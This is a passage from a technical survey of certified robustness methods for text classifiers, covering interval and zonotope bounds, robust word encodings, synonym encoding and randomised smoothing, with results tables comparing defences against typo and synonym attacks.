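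*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a different way to track how activations depend on each other. DeepT describes activations with a zonotope, in which each activation is a central value plus fixed multiples of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. If x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁, then x − x is exactly 0, because both copies contain the same e₁. Interval arithmetic would give a range of −1 to 1.

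Affine operations only change the central values and the multiples, so they lose no precision. Multiplication produces squared or mixed terms, which the program replaces with a new unknown. Suppose q = 1.5 + 0.5e₁ and k = e₁, which depend on the same input. Their product is 1.5e₁ + 0.5e₁². The last term lies between 0 and 0.5, so the program writes it as 0.25 + 0.25e₂ and gets a range of −1.5 to 2. The true range is −1 to 2, while separate intervals for q and k would give −2 to 2. Tracking this shared dependence matters in attention because queries and keys come from the same text.

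Each such replacement adds an unknown, so the description grows as it passes through the network, and the program must occasionally merge unknowns to limit the computation. Ordinary zonotopes also fit a Euclidean ball badly. The smallest box around a ball of radius 1 in 128 dimensions has corners about 11.3 from the centre. DeepT therefore uses "multi-norm" zonotopes, in which some of the unknowns must jointly stay within a ball. Bonaert and colleagues applied it to Transformers that had up to 12 layers, as many as BERT, but were much narrower. They let one word's embedding vary within a ball.

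DeepT also handles the softmax more carefully than the 2020 method. It writes the weight of the first position as:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + … + exp(s_L − s₁))

This form avoids multiplying two uncertain quantities. DeepT also requires the weights to add up to one, a constraint Shi and colleagues had not used.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, found that much of the remaining looseness came from replacing a curve with a straight line twice, once for the exponentials and once for the reciprocal. They instead derived a curved bound on the whole softmax and drew one tangent plane to it at the end. Their best bounds use the logarithm of the weight, −log(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + …), which is easier to bound closely because it curves in only one direction.

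For example, with two positions and s₂ − s₁ between −2 and 2, the weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. At the midpoint, where the scores are equal, the true weight is 0.5. The older linear bounds give a range of 0.21 to 0.91 at that point, so their upper limit is looser than the constant 0.88. Bounding the whole expression without the logarithm gives 0.21 to 0.79, and the logarithmic version gives 0.32 to 0.67.

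The new softmax bounds helped much more on images than on text. For a medium-sized attention network that recognises handwritten digits, they raised the share of images that Wei and colleagues could certify from 30.0% to 71.6% at one setting. For text, Wei and colleagues tested a Transformer with 74% clean accuracy on SST, letting each coordinate of a sentence's embedding move by up to a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.02, every method certified 68.8% of the sentences. With a limit of 0.16, the older bounds certified 26.4% and the best new ones 28.2%. Something other than the softmax must cause most of the looseness in that Transformer. The products are one candidate, since Wei and colleagues left tighter bounds on them to future work.

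### From balls to synonym lists

A certificate for a ball covers every small movement of a word's vector, including movements to points where there is no word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a ball may contain few meaningful substitutes and that this limits the practical value of their certificates for language. A one-word ball certificate implies robustness to that word's synonyms only if all of them lie inside the ball, and even then it doesn't cover two substitutions at once. The certified radii in the table above are also hard to convert into certified accuracy because they don't show how many real substitutes each ball contains.

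Linear bounds can handle synonym lists directly. When the lower bound on the margin is linear, each substitution changes it by a fixed amount, regardless of the substitutions at other positions. The program can therefore search each position separately for the substitute that lowers the bound most. If the attacker can make at most δ substitutions, the program adds up only the δ largest drops.

Suppose the lower bound is 2.0 for the original text, and the worst substitutes at its four positions reduce it by 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. The bound falls to −0.3 and the proof fails if all four words may change, but it falls only to 0.4 and the proof succeeds if at most two may change. IBP from a box around all the substitution sets would give the same bounds whether two or four words may change.

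Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. Their software library, auto_LiRPA, applies a linear bound to each operation in a network, so researchers don't have to rederive the calculation for every new architecture. It can also compute gradients of the bounds, which makes certified training possible. In their text experiments, they trained an LSTM and a small Transformer on SST, with synonym lists and at most six substitutions per sentence.

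Separately from the 12-layer experiment with one moving word, Bonaert and colleagues used DeepT to certify Transformers on sentences in which any number of words could change to listed synonyms. This is the guarantee over B(x) that Jia and colleagues had given for CNNs and LSTMs.

### Training the word vectors

Certified training with IBP has continued to improve, mostly on small networks. Jia and colleagues had used a trainable layer to narrow the box around each word's substitutes before the rest of the network used it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) train the word vectors themselves to narrow the box in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*.

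Their loss, EIBC, has two parts. For each word and each coordinate, it finds the largest difference between the word and any of its synonyms, then adds up these differences over all coordinates. Making this sum smaller shrinks the box. Synonym lists overlap, however, so pulling synonyms together can also pull unrelated words together through a chain of synonyms. The second part therefore pushes each word away from randomly chosen words that are not its synonyms, until they are a distance α apart:

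loss for word x = D(x) − average of min(d(x, w), α) over random non-synonyms w + α

D(x) is the sum of the largest differences, and d(x, w) is the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors. A low α leaves all words close together, which lowers clean accuracy, while a high α widens the boxes, which lowers certified accuracy.

Certified accuracy depends heavily on how D is measured. When Wang and colleagues used only the largest coordinate difference instead of the sum, certified accuracy on IMDB fell from 84.78% to 60.60%. An affine layer under IBP adds up the uncertainty from all the coordinates, so shrinking only the widest one does little.

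The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with the substitution lists of Jia and colleagues and no limit on the number of changed words.

| Training | Network | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, as in Jia and colleagues | CNN | 67.83 | 85.94 | 66.17 |
| IBP, retuned | Larger CNN | 76.73 | 88.72 | 69.15 |
| EIBC vectors, then normal training | Larger CNN | 72.37 | 89.51 | 66.86 |
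| EIBC and IBP | Larger CNN | 84.78 | 93.66 | 76.95 |

The third row is perhaps the most surprising. IBP certifies almost nothing for an ordinary CNN after normal training, but rearranging the word vectors was enough to certify 72.37% of IMDB reviews. The effect is fragile, however. Wang and colleagues stopped normal training after one pass over the data, and further passes reduced certified accuracy.

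EIBC added about eight points to IBP on IMDB. Retuning IBP and moving to a larger CNN had already added nearly nine, so comparisons with published IBP figures can exaggerate what a new method contributes.

Wang and colleagues also trained on part of each synonym list and measured certified accuracy on the whole list. IBP's accuracy fell quickly as they removed synonyms from training, while EIBC with normal training was much more stable. This partly answers the objection that a real attacker's list may differ from the defender's, although the certificate still covers only the full list used in the test.

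The combination with IBP could not be extended to BERT because the bounds on attention are too loose, and tighter word vectors shrink only the first interval box, the one around the input. On IMDB, the CNN nevertheless had higher certified accuracy than two BERT classifiers with randomised smoothing, which scored 69.20% and 75.25%, so a larger model doesn't always have higher certified accuracy.

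### A Transformer with a running state

In *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) applied intervals to a Transformer by rewriting its attention. In a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind most large language models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. A recurrent neural network (RNN), such as an LSTM, reads a text word by word and carries a running state.

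The rewriting uses the fact that a program can compute a weighted average one item at a time. Let s_i be the attention score of position i and v_i its value. The program keeps the average so far, f_i, and the logarithm of the total weight so far, g_i:

f_i = f_{i−1} + (v_i − f_{i−1}) × sigmoid(s_i − g_{i−1})

g_i = log(exp(g_{i−1}) + exp(s_i))

The sigmoid gives the new item's share of the total weight. Suppose three items have values 6, 2 and 1 and unnormalised weights 1, 1 and 2. The average starts at 6. The second item has half of the weight so far, so the average moves to 4. The third has half of the new total, so the average moves to 2.5, which equals the weighted average computed directly, (6 + 2 + 2)/4.

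A running state helps when the attacker may make only a few changes. Suppose the text is "A B", and the attacker may replace "A" with "a" or "B" with "b", but not both. Ordinary attention uses the keys of both words. A separate interval for each key has to include both versions of its word, so the bounds also cover "a b", which has two changes. With a running state, the program can keep one box for texts with no changes so far and another for texts with one change, so it never needs to combine two changes.

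The method, ARC-Tran, also covers edits that lengthen a text. An insertion gives every later word a new position vector. Zhang and colleagues therefore store word and position vectors separately and add the two together only after the program has determined the word's new position.

The model tested on SST-2 was a one-layer Transformer with two attention heads. The attacker could replace up to two words with synonyms and duplicate up to two words. The sets of sentences this allowed were small enough to enumerate, so robust accuracy is exact. All figures are percentages.

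| Accuracy | Normal training | Data augmentation | HotFlip training | ARC-Tran training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.90 | 80.51 | 79.79 | 79.19 |
| Robust | 63.32 | 67.33 | 71.22 | 72.71 |
| Certified | 9.06 | 8.95 | 14.22 | 64.80 |

Training with ARC-Tran raised certified accuracy by about 51 points over HotFlip training but robust accuracy by only 1.5 points. The HotFlip-trained Transformer was therefore nearly as robust, and ARC-Tran training mainly made robustness easier to prove. Easier proofs are useful when there are too many perturbed inputs to enumerate, but here there were few enough to check the HotFlip-trained model exhaustively.

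The rewriting applies to one attention layer. The test network also omitted layer normalisation. Computing attention one position at a time is much slower on graphics processors than the usual matrix multiplication. Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the intervals with zonotopes, which could preserve the constraint that the new item's share and the old average's share add up to one.

### Limits on how fast the output can change

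Another approach limits how sensitive the model is, without computing a range for every activation. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K × d. If a text's margin is 2.5 and each edit can change it by at most 1, two edits can't make it negative. Finding the margin takes only one ordinary run of the model.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies convolutional classifiers against typos. It derives their Lipschitz constants with respect to Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, and trains the classifiers to keep the constant at 1. Certified accuracy on AG News was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. Huang and colleagues measured 87.1% robust accuracy for two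 typos on the same collection, but their attacker could only replace a letter with one on a neighbouring key, rather than insert, delete or replace any character.

Growth-bound methods use a more detailed measure of sensitivity to synonyms. A growth bound matrix contains the greatest rate at which each input coordinate can change each output anywhere in the permitted region. Multiplying this matrix by the distances to the substitutes gives an upper bound on the change in each output. Bouri and Saoud (2025) introduced the method in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP via the Growth Bound Matrix Approach*. They added a penalty on the matrix to the training loss of CNNs, LSTMs and state space models, which process text in sequence as LSTMs do.

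A bound based on a function's greatest slope can be too loose if the slope varies. For example, the slope of x + 0.1x² rises from 1 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 1, so this bound allows the function to increase by 1.2 over that range. A second-order bound uses the slope at the start and a limit on how fast the slope can change. It gives 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is the true increase.

In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) extend growth bounds by also bounding the Hessian, the table of rates at which the gradient changes, and penalising both bounds during training. The resulting limit on the change in the output has a linear part and a quadratic part. They report that combining the growth-bound and Hessian penalties raises certified accuracy by up to 23.4% over earlier methods, with a clean accuracy of 88.4% on IMDB. They derived the method only for LSTMs and CNNs. Applying it to a Transformer would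 require bounding the second derivatives of attention, where products and softmax make both the gradient and its rate of change depend on many positions.

### How large a model these methods can handle

The largest pre-trained Transformer certified in these experiments is TinyBERT, which has four layers and about 14.5 million parameters, compared with 110 million for standard BERT. Its certificates cover changes to one word's embedding within a ball. DeepT certified narrower networks with up to 12 layers, also for changes to one word within a ball. Certificates for substitutions from synonym lists exist for small Transformers trained from scratch, but are most extensive for CNNs with a few layers.

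Computing time alone probably doesn't rule out analysing a BERT-sized model. Going from three layers to six multiplied o-BuFFeT's time on SST by about 9.6. If doubling the layers again had the same effect, a 12-layer network of that width would take around two and a half hours per test. BERT is wider, and a full analysis would repeat the test for each word, so this would be slow but possible for a few important texts. Loose bounds are the bigger obstacle. The proved radius in the three-layer Yelp network was already only 7% of the distance to a harmful word, and an improvement of 3.6 times at best doesn't make up for the looseness that many more layers would add. None of these methods has yet certified an ordinary fine-tuned BERT against an attacker who can choose freely from a synonym list at every position.

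## Robust encodings, from 2020

The methods so far follow a whole set of texts through the model's layers, and their bounds loosen with every layer. Jones and colleagues reduce the set before the model reads it. In their framework, RobEn, a fixed function α turns a text x into an encoding, and an ordinary classifier g labels the encoding:

f(x) = g(α(x))

If α gives "the movie was bad" and "the moviie waas bad" the same encoding, g must give them the same label, whatever its size or architecture. The function α stays fixed, and g is trained in the usual way on the encoded training texts. Jones and colleagues used BERT for g.

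A good encoder needs stability, meaning that the permitted alterations of a text map to only one or a few encodings, and fidelity, meaning that the encodings keep enough information for accurate classification. These goals conflict. If an encoder gives every text the same encoding, it is perfectly stable, but the classifier can't tell texts apart. Leaving every text unchanged keeps all the information but provides no protection against attacks.

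### Clusters of words

Jones and colleagues applied this to typos. The attacker can make one edit to each word but can't change its first or last letter. The encoder handles each word without using its context. It starts from a vocabulary of 100,000 common English words, sorted into clusters, and replaces each word with the most frequent member of its cluster. The encoded text still consists of ordinary words, so BERT can use what it learned in pre-training.

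Most typos are not in the vocabulary. For these, the encoder finds every vocabulary word that a permitted edit could have turned into the typo, and uses the encoding of the most frequent one. For example, "aet" could come from "at" or "abet", so it gets the encoding of "at". If a string is not a permitted typo of any vocabulary word, the encoder replaces it with BERT's mask symbol, which stands for a hidden word during pre-training.

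Let ρ(w) be the relative frequency of word w in general English, and R(w) the set of encodings that w and its typos can reach. The stability of a clustering is:

stability = − the sum over all words w of ρ(w) × |R(w)|

The frequencies add up to one, so the best possible value is −1, which occurs when every word reaches only one encoding. This requires any two words that share a typo to be in the same cluster. Connected-component clustering ensures this by linking every pair of words that share a typo and putting all words joined by a chain of links into one cluster. The words "at" and "about" have no typo in common, but "abet" shares the typo "aet" with "at" and the typo "abot" with "about", so all three words go into the same cluster.

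Fidelity is harder to define, because the information a classifier needs depends on its task, and Jones and colleagues wanted one encoder for many tasks. They therefore measure how much the clusters blur the identity of words. Each word w has a vector v_w with a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere, and each cluster has the average μ of its members' vectors, weighted by frequency:

fidelity = − the sum over all words w of ρ(w) × (distance from v_w to the μ of its cluster)²

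For a cluster of two words with frequencies p and q, the loss of fidelity is 2pq/(p + q). If one word is much rarer, the loss is about twice its frequency. The reasoning is that a classifier learns to treat the shared encoding as the common word, so the merge harms only sentences containing the rare word. If the two words are equally common, the loss equals the frequency of either one.

Agglomerative clustering looks for a compromise by maximising a mixture of the two:

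score = γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

The clustering algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two linked clusters whose merger raises the score most, and stops when no merger would raise it. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3, the value that gave the highest robust accuracy on the SST-2 development set.

The table shows the choice for an invented three-word vocabulary in which "at" occurs 400 times, "about" 200 times and "abet" once. All signs are reversed, so lower numbers are better.

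| Clusters | Stability term | Fidelity term | Mixture at γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate words | 603 | 0 | 422.1 |
| "at" with "abet", "about" alone | 602 | 2.0 | 422.0 |
| All three together | 601 | 268.2 | 501.2 |

With three separate clusters, only "abet" is unstable, because the typos it shares with the common words "at" and "about" are assigned to their clusters. Joining "abet" to one of them helps slightly. Protecting it completely would require merging "at" and "about", and the harm from no longer distinguishing those two words would far outweigh the benefit of protecting such a rare one.

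### Counting every outcome

Suppose the four words of a sentence can reach 1, 2, 1 and 3 encodings respectively. The sentence can then reach 1 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 encodings, so six runs of BERT cover every permitted typo, even if the sentence has hundreds of millions of misspelled variants.

BERT is robust on the sentence if and only if it gets all six encodings right. One error is enough for an attack to succeed, because the attacker chooses the permitted spelling of each word independently and can therefore produce any of the six. IBP, by contrast, can fail to certify a text even when the model is robust on it.

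With agglomerative clusters, 65.6% of the test examples in SST-2 could reach only one encoding, so no typo in them can change the answer of any model that reads the encodings, even one with random weights. The average over six tasks was 45.9%, and the lowest share was 25.2%, for RTE, a collection of sentence pairs. With connected components, the average rose to 61.9%. This average is below 100% because test texts contain words outside the vocabulary, which the clustering did not take into account.

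Since the total is a product, a few unstable words can make it large. Fourteen words with two encodings each give 16,384 combinations. Jones and colleagues counted any text with more than 10,000 combinations as a success for the attacker, a rule that affected 0.009% of their test examples.

The program can easily enforce a limit on the number of misspelled words by skipping the combinations that exceed it. On each of the six tasks, misspelling four words did as much damage as misspelling all of them. Jones and colleagues say that earlier certification methods can't give tighter guarantees under such a limit. That is true of the box that Jia and colleagues draw around all the substitutes, but Huang and colleagues designed their simplex for such limits.

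### Results on six tasks

The tasks come from GLUE. They are to decide whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same, whether one sentence implies another (MNLI and RTE), and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). The typo corrector, developed by Pruthi and colleagues, is a neural network that predicts the intended words before BERT processes the text. All figures are percentages.

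| Task | BERT, clean | BERT, attack | Typo corrector, clean | Typo corrector, attack | RobEn, clean | RobEn, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 8.7 | 89.6 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| MRPC | 87.7 | 10.0 | 80.9 | 30.1 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 17.4 | 87.6 | 52.0 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 0.7 | 75.9 | 23.0 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 0.7 | 80.5 | 32.3 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
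| RTE | 71.1 | 1.8 | 54.9 | 21.3 | 59.2 | 49.8 |
| Average | 86.2 | 6.6 | 78.2 | 35.3 | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The RobEn columns show results for agglomerative clusters. The attack columns use a weak search that keeps the five best altered texts at each step and tries only a few spellings of each word. The typo corrector's robust accuracy is therefore probably well below 35.3%, and RobEn's lead is at least 36 points. Training BERT on randomly misspelled texts raised its accuracy under the same attack to only 12.2%.

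Reading encodings instead of the original words lowers BERT's accuracy by 10.1 points on average, and the worst typos lower it by only another 4.8. The loss of clean accuracy ranges from 3.9 points on MRPC to 15.5 on MNLI, perhaps because a single word in MNLI can decide whether one sentence implies another. On RTE, which has two labels, a robust accuracy of 49.8% is about what guessing would achieve.

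Connected components reached an average clean accuracy of 72.7% and a robust accuracy of 70.0%. Agglomerative clustering gained 3.4 points of clean accuracy but only 1.3 points of robust accuracy, because it is less stable.

RobEn restores misspelled words less accurately than a real typo corrector, but the program can list all of RobEn's possible outputs. A real corrector's mistakes depend on the exact misspelling, so finding its worst case requires checking every misspelled version of the text. A perfect corrector would be a better encoder than RobEn because it would restore every word.

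In another experiment, the attacker could freely reorder the inner letters of every word. A beam search reduced BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%. With connected components, clean accuracy and robust accuracy were both 81.4%, because reordering can't change a word's first letter, its last letter or the collection of letters in between. The encoder only confuses words that share all three, such as "form" and "from".

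Perfect stability required little sacrifice here because reordering is transitive. If one string can be reordered into a second, and the second into a third, then the first can be reordered directly into the third, so every cluster contains only words that the attacker could exchange. One-letter edits aren't transitive, so their clusters grow along chains like the one from "at" to "about".

### Why synonyms are harder

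Synonyms form much longer chains. A chain might run from "good" to "decent", "passable", "mediocre", "poor" and finally "bad", with each word close in meaning to the next. Before turning to IBP, Jia and colleagues considered giving all linked words a single vector. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 would have shared one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier could do very little with such a vocabulary.

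Another 24,389 words had no synonyms, so the giant class contained about three quarters of the words that had any. The problem comes from how the lists are made. Jia and colleagues take up to eight nearest neighbours of each word within a fixed distance, and two words near a third needn't be near each other. Recent work on certification still uses such lists. Bouri and colleagues (2026), for example, take the nearest neighbours within a fixed Euclidean distance. Their method and IBP have no difficulty with these lists because they use a separate list for each word and don't need to divide the vocabulary into classes.

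Jones and colleagues write that RobEn "extends easily" to synonym substitutions, but they report no experiments on them. The claim is formally correct, because any clustering of the vocabulary defines an encoder, and a program can find the clusters that contain a word's synonyms and enumerate the combinations. Agglomerative clustering could also break the chain of synonyms between "good" and "bad".

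However, cutting a chain reduces stability more with synonyms than with typos. A typo is usually a meaningless string, so the encoder can assign it to whichever word is more common. That keeps "at" stable, and only "abet" becomes unstable. A synonym is itself a word and already belongs to a cluster. If "good" and "great" are permitted substitutes for each other but have different encodings, both are unstable, however common they are. Merging them improves the stability term, which is how the giant class forms.

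Longer texts make this worse, because fourteen unstable words are enough to exceed the limit of 10,000 combinations, and an IMDB review can have hundreds of words. Exact counting would be practical on such reviews only if the synonym encoder were very stable, and nobody has shown that an encoder can be that stable and still preserve the difference between praise and criticism. RobEn's procedure does extend easily, as claimed, but there is no evidence that its results would carry over.

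### The Synonym Encoding Method

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, had already built an encoder for synonyms. Their method, SEM, goes through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the rarest. For each word that has no code yet, it does the following:

1. It looks up the word's ten nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5, in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart.
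2. If any of them already has a code, the word takes the code of the closest such neighbour. Otherwise, the word becomes its own code.
3. All of its neighbours that still have no code receive the same one.

The model then trains normally on the encoded texts. SEM doesn't guarantee that synonyms get the same code, although Wang and colleagues describe the aim as giving all synonymous variants of a text the same code, and the survey by Goyal and colleagues repeats that SEM maps all synonyms to a unique encoding. For example, four words A, B, C and D could lie in a row, each 0.4 from the next, so that only adjacent words count as synonyms. If A and D are the most frequent, B gets A's code and C gets D's. The synonyms B and C then have different codes, so an attacker who swaps them changes the model's input. If the words in order of frequency are A, B, C, D, all four get A's code, although A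 and D are 1.2 apart.

Like RobEn, SEM thus either splits some pairs of synonyms or merges words that aren't synonyms. Wang and colleagues illustrate such a split when they discuss the order in which SEM processes words. They found that this order greatly affects robustness but has little effect on clean accuracy. Going through the dictionary in random order gave poor results, though still better than normal or adversarial training. Sorting only the 5,000 most frequent words recovered most of the benefit for CNNs and LSTMs.

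They tested SEM on 200 texts per model and dataset, using a greedy search, the PWWS search and the genetic search by Alzantot and colleagues. The table shows the lowest of the three accuracies under attack, in percent. Yahoo! Answers is a collection of questions and answers on ten topics.

| Dataset and model | Normal, clean | Normal, attack | IBP, clean | IBP, attack | SEM, clean | SEM, attack |
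|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 88.7 | 4.4 | 78.6 | 71.5 | 86.8 | 66.4 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 87.3 | 2.2 | 79.5 | 69.0 | 86.8 | 72.2 |
| IMDB, BERT | 92.3 | 24.5 | – | – | 89.5 | 89.3 |
| AG News, CNN | 92.3 | 36.0 | 89.4 | 85.0 | 89.7 | 80.0 |
| AG News, LSTM | 92.6 | 29.0 | 86.3 | 76.5 | 90.9 | 85.0 |
| AG News, BERT | 94.6 | 58.5 | – | – | 94.1 | 88.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 68.4 | 10.3 | 64.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 | 49.4 |
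| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 71.6 | 15.8 | 51.2 | 30.0 | 69.0 | 48.6 |
| Yahoo! Answers, BERT | 77.7 | 15.7 | – | – | 76.2 | 66.4 |

SEM lowers clean accuracy by at most 2.8 points in these experiments and works with BERT. It did better than IBP for LSTMs and worse for CNNs. But the SEM figures are accuracies under attack, so they are only upper limits on robust accuracy. The greedy search lowered the IMDB CNN's accuracy by about 20 points, which would have been impossible if every permitted substitute had the same code as the original word.

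A guarantee would take little extra work for some texts. A program could look up the codes of every permitted substitute and enumerate the combinations, as Jones and colleagues do for typos. Any text in which all the substitutes keep their codes would need only one run of the model. Wang and colleagues don't report how many texts would pass such a check, so their results don't show how many of the texts that survived the three searches are robust. This matters most for the BERT result on IMDB, where 89.3% could reflect stability or a search that missed successful attacks because of the clusters.

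They also asked whether merging words destroys useful distinctions. When they replaced 10% of the words in AG News articles with arbitrary words, a normally trained CNN lost only 2.4% of its accuracy. This is weak evidence for other tasks, because a news article usually contains many words that reveal its topic, while a short review may depend on one adjective. SEM's small loss of clean accuracy on IMDB is more convincing evidence that merging keeps useful distinctions.

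*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) reports accuracies under the PWWS attack about 5 to 10% higher than SEM's. The SEM figures come from the earlier paper because no code was available, so part of the gap may come from differences in experimental set-up. Its results are also accuracies under attack.

### Encodings compared with interval bounds

The main advantage of encodings over IBP is that the proof doesn't depend on the classifier's arithmetic. The depth, attention and normalisation that make intervals useless on BERT don't affect the number of encodings a text can reach, and neither do subword pieces. A defender could replace BERT with a larger model without changing the encoder.

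One set of clusters also served all six GLUE tasks, although Jones and colleagues tuned γ on only one of them. With IBP, robustness comes from the model's weights, so each task needs its own certified training, which is slower than normal training. RobEn needs normal fine-tuning for each task, plus one clustering that takes a lot of computation. Checking a text can take longer with RobEn than with IBP, where the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of alterations. RobEn runs the model once for each encoding the alterations can reach, which can mean one run for some texts and thousands for others.

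Both methods lose clean accuracy, for different reasons. Tighter bounds or better training might recover some of IBP's loss. An encoder discards distinctions between words before training begins, and a classifier can recover them only from the surrounding words. Jones and colleagues suggest encoders that use context. This would raise fidelity, but one typo could then change the encodings of several words, and the simple product that makes exact counting possible would no longer apply.

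IBP handles overlapping synonym lists easily but does poorly on typos in a subword model, while RobEn works well when the alterations fall into small, separate groups. Jones and colleagues expect added sentences and rearranged syntax to be harder to combine with encodings.

They do make one direct comparison, on SST-2, reporting a robust accuracy of 80.7% for RobEn and 74.9% for the certified training of Huang and colleagues. The second figure is a mistake. In Huang and colleagues' results, a network with ordinary adversarial training had 74.9% accuracy under the HotFlip attack. The network with IBP training had a robust accuracy of 73.1%, so the correct figure would have favoured RobEn even more.

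Even the corrected comparison is weak evidence about which method is better, because the attackers differ. Neither attacker's set of permitted typos contains the other's, although Jones and colleagues describe the set used by Huang and colleagues as smaller. RobEn's attacker can insert, delete and swap letters in every word. The attacker in the IBP experiment can change only three characters, each to one on a neighbouring key, but these can include the first letter of a word. One successful attack turned "your" into "tour". RobEn's certificates don't cover that change, and RobEn can't put the two words in the same cluster, because all the words in a cluster have the same first and last letters.

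The models also differ. Huang and colleagues used a small character-level CNN with a clean accuracy of 79.8% after normal training, whereas BERT starts from 93.8%. From these baselines, guaranteed robustness lowered accuracy by 6.7 points with IBP and 13.1 points with RobEn. RobEn's drop is larger, but it lets the defender use a much stronger model, which more than made up for the loss on SST-2.

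The comparison with Pruthi and colleagues is fairer. Their typo corrector reached 75.0% on SST-2 against one typo per sentence, under the same rule about first and last letters. RobEn's 80.7% holds against attacks that can put one typo in every word, which include all the single-typo attacks.

### A later test outside the rules

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested RobEn with a stronger search called Charmer. At each step, Charmer finds the 20 positions in a sentence that influence the model most, tries every insertion, deletion and replacement there, and keeps the most damaging edit. It makes up to ten edits on SST-2.

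They trained a new BERT on the agglomerative clusters and reached a clean accuracy of 83.9%. They then attacked it under five rules taken from the earlier typo experiments and dropped the rules one at a time. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified sentences on which the attack succeeded.

| Rule dropped | Typo corrector | RobEn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 0.96 |
| No second edit to the same word | 74.1 | 5.5 |
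| No edits to words of fewer than four characters | 74.6 | 0.96 |
| Last character fixed | 93.9 | 71.7 |
| First character fixed | 98.6 | 88.9 |
| Only lowercase English letters | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| All five | 100 | 100 |

When the attack followed the rules, the guarantee held up very well. The attack succeeded on 0.96% of sentences, compared with 96.65% against an undefended BERT. This is consistent with the theory, since the exact counts of Jones and colleagues imply that some permitted typo would fool their similar model on about 2.9% of the sentences it classifies correctly. Dropping the rule about short words made no difference, as expected, because RobEn's definition already lets the attacker edit them.

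The encoder gives almost no protection against edits outside the rules, probably largely because of how it treats unknown strings. If the attacker changes the first letter of "terrible" to x, the result is not a permitted typo of any vocabulary word, so the encoder replaces it with the mask symbol. With a single edit, the attacker can delete any word or turn it into a different vocabulary word.

Two edits inside the same word can also produce an unknown string, so Charmer's 5.5% success rate with repeated edits looks suspiciously low. The first edit usually leaves the encoding unchanged, so a search that evaluates one edit at a time won't favor editing that word again. A search that tried pairs of edits might do much better. RobEn's certificates don't cover this case, so 5.5% is not an upper bound on the success rate.

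Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind give a false sense of robustness, and that adversarial training is more promising for character-level attacks. The first point is fair if someone presents RobEn as a defence against typos in general. The rule about outer letters comes from research on how people read scrambled words, and a spammer has no reason to follow it. But the certificates were only meant to cover attacks that follow the rule, and the experiment did not show any of them to be wrong.

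The evidence for adversarial training is less complete. Training BERT against Charmer reduced the success rate of a single unrestricted edit from 64.0% to 20.3%, with a clean accuracy of 87.2%. About 69% of all sentences therefore remain correct after one edit anywhere, as measured by one search. RobEn guarantees 80.7% accuracy after an edit inside every word, but only if each word's first and last letters stay in place. A defender who expects a few arbitrary edits might prefer adversarial training, even without a proof.

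The defender could also rebuild the clusters for a larger set of typos. If typos can change the first letter, "cat", "hat" and "mat" become neighbours, and chains of neighbours join far more of the vocabulary. Jones and colleagues don't test this, but their results suggest that clean accuracy would fall further.

Other researchers have tried to give misspelled words vectors that are similar, but not identical, to those of the original words. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) builds each token's vector from the bytes that spell it and checks, on 110 pairs of prompts, whether a small language model still predicts the same next token after a typo. Using similar vectors keeps distinctions that a cluster would erase. But a network can respond differently to similar vectors, so a guarantee would again require bounds on how the difference affects every step of the network's computation.

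## Randomised smoothing, 2020–2026

Like encodings, which give the classifier the same input for many different texts, randomised smoothing allows a proof that doesn't depend on the classifier's arithmetic. The program makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs an ordinary classifier on each one, and returns the label with the most votes. If an attacker's change hardly affects which copies the program is likely to make, it can't affect the vote much either, whatever the classifier does with each copy.

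### Why overlapping copies give a proof

Suppose the program replaces "good" with a random choice among "good", "great", "nice" and "fine". An attacker changes "good" to "great", which the program replaces with a random choice among "great", "good", "nice" and "superb". Three of the four possible copies are the same for both texts, so the classifier labels them the same way. If it labels all four copies of the original text positive, at least three quarters of the votes on the altered text will be positive, even if it labels the "superb" copy negative.

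Write p(x, c) for the probability that a random copy of x receives the label c. The program draws each word independently, so the overlaps multiply. Two changed words with an overlap of 3/4 each leave 9/16 of the copies in common, and no label's share of the vote can move by more than 7/16. For a whole text the limit is:

|p(x′, c) − p(x, c)| ≤ 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L, for every x′ in B(x)

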